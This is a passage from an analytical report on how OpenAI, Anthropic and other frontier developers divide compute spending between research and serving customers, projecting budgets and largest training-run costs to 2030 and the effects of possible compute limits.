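Amodei thought that without such growth, R&D would settle at around half of compute, because each extra dollar of research buys less than the one before. If compute is the only cost, the largest share of it that a company can spend on R&D without outside money equals its gross margin on serving. In another of Amodei's examples, $50 billion of serving compute brings in $150 billion of revenue, a margin of 67%, so the company can spend another $50 billion on research and still make a $50 billion profit. OpenAI's margin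 in 2025 was between 33% and 43%, so investors had to pay for part of its research. Anthropic's was probably above 80% in the first half of 2026, enough to cover its larger R&D share.

Amodei also said that demand sets the split in the short run. A company buys compute in advance, and if more customers arrive than it expected, serving them leaves fewer chips for research. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits this poorly. Demand far exceeded its plans, but cheaper serving and short-term rentals seem to have let serving's share of compute fall.

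Growth is probably the main reason that OpenAI and Anthropic spend more on compute for R&D than for serving (perhaps 65% confidence). Competition and reusable research explain why R&D spending is always large, but they would apply just as much in a market that had stopped growing. The split depends on the growth a company expects, which may not arrive. xAI, for example, built more capacity than Grok needed and rented much of it out.

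The best test of whether growth or competition explains R&D's share will come when growth slows. If serving grew by only 30% a year, R&D's share would be 53% under the formula with a six-month delay. If OpenAI and Anthropic both expected growth that slow and still spent 65% or more of their compute budgets on R&D two years later, competition would be the better explanation. The growth explanation would also be weakened if the faster-growing of the two companies repeatedly spent the smaller share on R&D.

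## Projecting the split to 2030 and the size of training runs

A leading developer will probably spend several times as much on compute in 2030 as OpenAI is spending in 2026. There is about an even chance that serving will take more than half of that spending. The largest training run of 2030 will probably cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of R&D spending will go to final runs. That share affects the estimate more than the split between R&D and serving does.

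### From a year's budget to one run

Four numbers give the cost of a developer's largest run:

- largest run = total compute spending × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D × largest run's share of final runs

Suppose a developer spends $50 billion on compute in a year, roughly OpenAI's plan for 2026. If 50 to 70% of that goes to R&D, the R&D budget is $25 billion to $35 billion. If final training runs take 10 to 25% of the R&D budget, they cost $2.5 billion to $8.75 billion in total. GPT-4.5 accounted for about 80% of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024, and Hailuo 02 for about 40% of MiniMax's in 2025. If the developer's largest run takes a share in that range, it costs between $1 billion and $7 billion, or 3 to 18 times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's.

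At $2 per H100-hour and 25% utilisation, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The largest run would therefore take between 4 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

OpenAI's R&D share is within the 50 to 70% range, but Anthropic's may be slightly above it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which is only 27% of its compute expense. The article also puts R&D compute at $9.7 billion, but that can't be right, because Anthropic spent less than $9 billion on all its compute.

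### OpenAI's rising forecasts

OpenAI has raised its projections of compute spending many times.

| Date of forecast | Period covered | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early projection | To the end of the decade | $120–160 billion |
| Late 2025 | 2025–2028 | about $235 billion |
| February 2026, told to investors | To 2030 | about $600 billion |
| Early 2026, internal | To 2030 | $665 billion |
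| July 2026, press report | To 2030 | $750 billion |
| July 2026, presentation | 2026–2030 | about $856 billion |

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives the early projection of $200 billion in total spending, with 60 to 80% going to training and running AI. The Information reported the $235 billion figure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* notes that the February figure came months after Altman spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. The last three figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, Hess's *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026), and Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

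Some of these increases may come from changes in definition. Stan points out that the July presentation counted "infrastructure" as well as computing power. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that the $750 billion figure was still current in September. The two July figures therefore probably cover different things.

Only the early 2026 forecast can be broken down by both year and use. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030* gives $121 billion for research compute in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less than $100 billion in 2030 (it prints "million", evidently a mistake). The yearly figures from the two reports add up to about $440 billion, so both probably describe the same forecast, and The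 Decoder's "training" probably means all R&D compute.

OpenAI's forecasts of revenue and gross margin provide an estimate of its serving costs. The Decoder reports forecast revenue of $30 billion in 2026 and $62 billion in 2027, and The Information reports $284 billion in 2030. The table assumes that revenue grows steadily between 2027 and 2030 and that the margin rises evenly from 52% to 67%, the ends of OpenAI's range.

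| $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 32 | 65 | 121 | 122 | 99 |
| Serving, estimated | 14 | 27 | 42 | 63 | 94 |
| R&D share | 69% | 70% | 74% | 66% | 51% |

The total is about $680 billion, close to the reported $665 billion. OpenAI therefore seems to have expected R&D to make up around 70% of compute spending until 2028 and about half by 2030.

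The projected fall in R&D compute spending in 2030 deserves some suspicion. OpenAI forecast that it would burn cash every year until 2030, then generate a $39 billion cash surplus. If R&D compute spending stayed at its 2029 level, more than half of that surplus would disappear. The drop may be a real plan, or OpenAI may have included it just to make the forecast end in profit. The Information asks how anyone can take OpenAI's revenue forecasts for 2030 seriously, and mentions investor Jim Chanos's suggestion that the projections might be "just guesses".

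By July, OpenAI had raised its revenue forecast for 2030 to $350 billion. Stan notes that the company's projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 had fallen to $278 billion, from about $305 billion in May. But the yearly figures in the early 2026 forecast add up to $179 billion. OpenAI can raise its compute plans faster than its cash burn because partners finance much of the construction.

### Anthropic's lower forecast

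The Information reported that even in its optimistic forecast, Anthropic planned to spend less than a third of OpenAI's $235 billion. That is under $78 billion, apparently for 2025 to 2028. Anthropic expected its spending growth to slow, although it forecast revenue growth similar to OpenAI's.

Anthropic will probably pass that total in 2027. It spent about $26 billion on compute from January 2025 to September 2026, and Sacra reports that another $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the following 12 months. Its revenue has also run ahead of plan. According to Briefly, Anthropic expected annual revenue to approach $150 billion in 2029, but by the end of October 2026 its annualized revenue was already $80 billion, by Sacra's estimate.

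No public version of Anthropic's forecast gives a split between R&D and serving for the years to 2030.

### AI 2027's forecast

The most detailed independent forecast is the April 2025 supplement to AI 2027, by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project. It models a leading company based on OpenAI. Dean expected chips to get 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow 1.65-fold, so the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold.

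| Share of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this division a best guess and the forecast of total compute an informed one. The division for late 2027 depends on the scenario, in which AI systems take over most research.

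The early columns probably overstate the share of spending on training runs at the expense of experiments. Denain and Wu's estimate for 2024 implies that final runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending. Dean's 40% also includes attempts at next-generation models that might never be released, but this difference can hardly explain the whole gap.

The forecast of training runs is also very high. In it, the leading company uses 2 × 10²⁸ operations for a run between April 2026 and March 2027. Even at the forecast's own low prices, that run would cost about $15 billion, more than twice the top of the range for a $50 billion year.

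### How the forecasts have done so far

| | Forecast | Result or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total spending, 2025 | $22 billion | $34 billion |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2025 | just over $9 billion | at least $10.6 billion |
| OpenAI's R&D compute, 2026 | $19 billion, later $32 billion | about $29 billion |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2026 | $8 billion, then $17 billion, then $25 billion | about $45 billion |
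| Leading company's compute, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | about $19 billion |
| Leading company's compute, 2026 | $30–40 billion | about $50 billion |

Fortune (2025) reported the $22 billion forecast in November 2025, with the year nearly over. The forecast and the audited $34 billion aren't fully comparable, because the audited figure includes share awards and the forecast was probably closer to a cash measure. The first two forecasts of R&D compute come from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The last two rows come from *AI 2027*, which forecasts higher costs in its section on finances than in its section on compute use.

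Almost every spending forecast was too low. Only OpenAI's latest R&D forecast for 2026 may turn out slightly high, but the $29 billion estimate is too rough to be sure.

AI 2027 was about right on the amount of compute but got the price wrong. It expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and OpenAI averaged about 900,000. Its lower cost figure implies $1.43 per H100-equivalent hour, while OpenAI paid about $2.41. It also slightly underestimated the world's supply, predicting 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, by which time chip makers had sold about 20 million.

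AI 2027's revenue forecast of $45 billion for 2026 is now below Anthropic's likely total of at least $50 billion. Its forecast of $140 billion for 2027 would require less than a doubling of Anthropic's October rate. *Comments on “AI 2027”* had called the 2027 figure implausible, since OpenAI itself didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029.

The forecast of how companies would divide their compute has done less well. AI 2027 predicted that serving would take 30% of compute in 2025, but OpenAI's share was probably about 44%. Its forecast of 28% for 2026 is close to Anthropic's share in the first half of the year but too low for OpenAI. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that overall AI progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and expected growth in training compute to slow.

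These results all come from a boom, so they don't show that forecasts for 2030 will also be too low. If demand is weaker than expected, those forecasts could be too high.

### What commitments settle

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion. According to Sacra, about $447.5 billion of this falls due before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic can't cancel much of this, but Kahn reports that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

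The contracts commit Anthropic to a minimum level of total spending. The $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 is 77% more than Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. From then until the end of 2030, payments due under existing contracts average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic could spend more by signing new contracts, or less if suppliers deliver late or agree to new terms.

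The amount of compute Anthropic buys doesn't determine how it uses the chips. Serving probably cost the company about $11 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic bought $69.8 billion of compute in the next 12 months, serving would take 16% of that if its cost stayed flat and 47% if its cost tripled. Weak demand would therefore raise the R&D share, at least until Anthropic rented out the spare chips or ran short of money.

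Some contracts name a use for the compute. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI says it has secured "next generation inference compute" from Nvidia. Even a contract for inference doesn't reserve the chips for customers, since R&D uses inference too.

Commitments are also a poor guide to spending in any single year. Tunguz spread OpenAI's $1.15 trillion of announced deals over the years to 2035 and got only $14 billion for 2026, less than a third of what OpenAI now expects to spend that year. Tunguz had to guess most of the timing. 鲍 and 张 note that OpenAI has given no timetable for its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, and that most of the 6 gigawatts it ordered from Oracle is still in development.

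### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow so fast partly because other users still have most of the world's AI compute. Josh You of Epoch AI calls this their headroom and calculates how soon they could use it up. Suppose the two companies have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. After t years, their share is:

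- share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The leading developers' share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's total.

The headroom could run out sooner. If the world's compute grows only 2.6-fold a year, the latest rate Epoch AI has measured, two companies that quadruple theirs each year would double their combined share in about 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three. Some of the remaining compute would also be hard for them to obtain, such as the chips Meta uses for its profitable recommender systems.

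But the leaders' growth may already be slowing. According to You, OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

Once the headroom is gone, either the leaders' growth must slow or world investment must accelerate. By You's estimate, continued fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or very roughly 7% of the world's current economic output. In You's view, this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

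Money is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so OpenAI's partners would need about $380 billion to expand its capacity from 1.9 gigawatts to 12. The same page says that five big cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can still borrow, and an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

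Progress would continue through a slowdown, because even flat spending would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving (You). But the difference in growth rates compounds to a large gap over four years, when fourfold annual growth multiplies a company's compute by 256 and 2.5-fold growth by only 39.

Training runs also have a practical limit on their length. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On that trend, developers would reach the limit around 2027. If compute per run has been growing fourfold a year, it would then grow about 2.9-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

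### Low and high cases for 2030

One leading developer's total spending in 2030 is $120 billion in the low case and $370 billion in the high case. The low figure is close to the yearly average in Anthropic's existing contracts. The high figure is what OpenAI would spend in 2030 if its yearly spending grew at a steady rate from $50 billion in 2026 and added up to its total of $856 billion.

| | 2026, low | 2026, high | 2030, low | 2030, high | 2030, high ÷ low |
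|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute spending | $50 billion | $50 billion | $120 billion | $370 billion | 3.1 |
| R&D share | 50% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| Final runs' share of R&D | 10% | 25% | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| All final runs | $2.5 billion | $8.75 billion | $1.8 billion | $78 billion | 43 |
| Largest run's share | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| Largest run | $1 billion | $7 billion | $0.7 billion | $62 billion | 86 |

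The final runs' share matters most, because its high value (30%) is six times its low value (5%). The low value is in line with rough estimates for GPT-5, and the high value is somewhat above MiniMax's share in 2025. Even a large shift from R&D to serving would change the size of the largest run by little more than a factor of two.

The four numbers are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the largest training run in 2030 would cost about $7 billion, with a 90% range of $2 billion to $22 billion. The $7 billion figure is two to three times the middle estimate for 2026. If each dollar buys 30 to 40% more computing every year, $7 billion would pay for about 10²⁸ operations in 2030, around 60 times the estimate for GPT-4.5.

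The $62 billion case would be difficult physically as well as financially. Even spread over nine months, such a run would need 14 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, about as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

### Three views of 2030

Data centre market analysts mostly expect inference to use most AI compute, reasoning that a developer trains a model once while customers use it all the time. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will take more than half of AI compute by 2030. Futurum (2026) estimates that inference overtook training in 2025 and will reach 71.7% of spending by 2030. ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* puts the crossover eight years later than Futurum does, so the three firms must be measuring different things.

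None of the three shows how a frontier developer divides its compute. Futurum forecasts a $42.2 billion market for training in 2030, less than half of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on R&D compute that year. A better argument for a shift toward serving is that R&D's share tends to fall when growth slows, and the limits on headroom make a slowdown likely before 2030. Customers would also have to want the extra capacity. *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. That is about one to six for every software engineer in the world, so agents would probably need to spread well beyond programming to use that capacity.

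In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the growth in compute goes to automated research instead. Once AI systems do the work of researchers, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. Running the AI researchers takes only 6% of compute in late 2027, because additional ones would only be waiting for experiments to finish. Serving falls to 13%, partly because the company delays releases and uses its best models internally.

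Some evidence favours this view. Research done by AI took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026. If R&D used two-thirds of the company's compute, that was about 8% of the total, twice AI 2027's figure for the year. However, Anthropic may count experiments that Dean puts in another category. Anthropic could also nearly afford such a split. Its cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 15% of revenue, so it could have spent more than five times as much on R&D compute as on serving, before salaries and other costs. But a company that served so few customers would leave a lot of revenue to its rivals, and OpenAI's margins are too low to pay for this split without large investments.

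People who extrapolate past growth in model size expect giant training runs to return. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models at the time of publication. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted trillion-dollar clusters, as *How did Leo do* recounts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars would pay for about 26 gigawatts, more than twice what OpenAI may have in total at the end of 2027.

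Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, cost roughly $500 million to train. If computing gets 30 to 40% cheaper each year, a run 1,000 times as large would cost $93 billion to $135 billion in 2030, well above the $62 billion case. Training in less precise arithmetic would reduce the cost, but probably not enough to fit the run into an ordinary R&D budget. The developer would have to believe that one enormous run was worth more than thousands of experiments, and recent spending suggests that developers favor experiments.

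There is perhaps a 50% chance that serving will take more than half of a leading developer's compute spending in 2030. If it doesn't, experiments and other research will probably take most of the rest. Final training runs have perhaps a 15% chance of exceeding 30% of R&D spending, which could happen whether or not serving takes more than half of the total. Faster automation of research would raise the odds of an R&D majority, and an early end to the investment boom would lower them.

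### How agreed limits would change the split

If companies or governments agreed to limit frontier development, the effect would depend on what they limited. Existing rules often set thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A cap on the size of a run would affect only the last step of the projection. Suppose a company planning a $7 billion run had to stop at 10²⁷ operations, which would cost about $2.2 billion. That would free $4.8 billion, or just under 10% of a $50 billion budget. If the company put all of it into experiments or smaller runs, the R&D share would stay the same.

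A limit on total R&D compute would shift the split much more. If OpenAI had to reduce R&D from $29 billion to $15 billion of its $50 billion in compute spending, it would have another $14 billion of compute for customers, increasing serving by 67%. Developers would have a strong reason to cut prices, raise usage limits or give free users better models, because long-term contracts oblige them to pay for the chips anyway. They could also rent chips to companies outside the agreement, which might use them for the same kind of research. Over time, developers would probably sign fewer contracts, so total spending would fall.

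Slower releases would also keep each model in service longer. That would make it worthwhile to spend more on training each model so that it costs less to run.

Any limit on R&D compute would have to define R&D by purpose. If regulators counted all inference as serving, a developer could generate synthetic data, run automated researchers and produce attempts for reinforcement learning without any of that compute counting toward the limit. The regular, audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would help only if auditors could see what each job was for. If the agreement exempted safety research, the auditors would also have to decide which experiments qualified.
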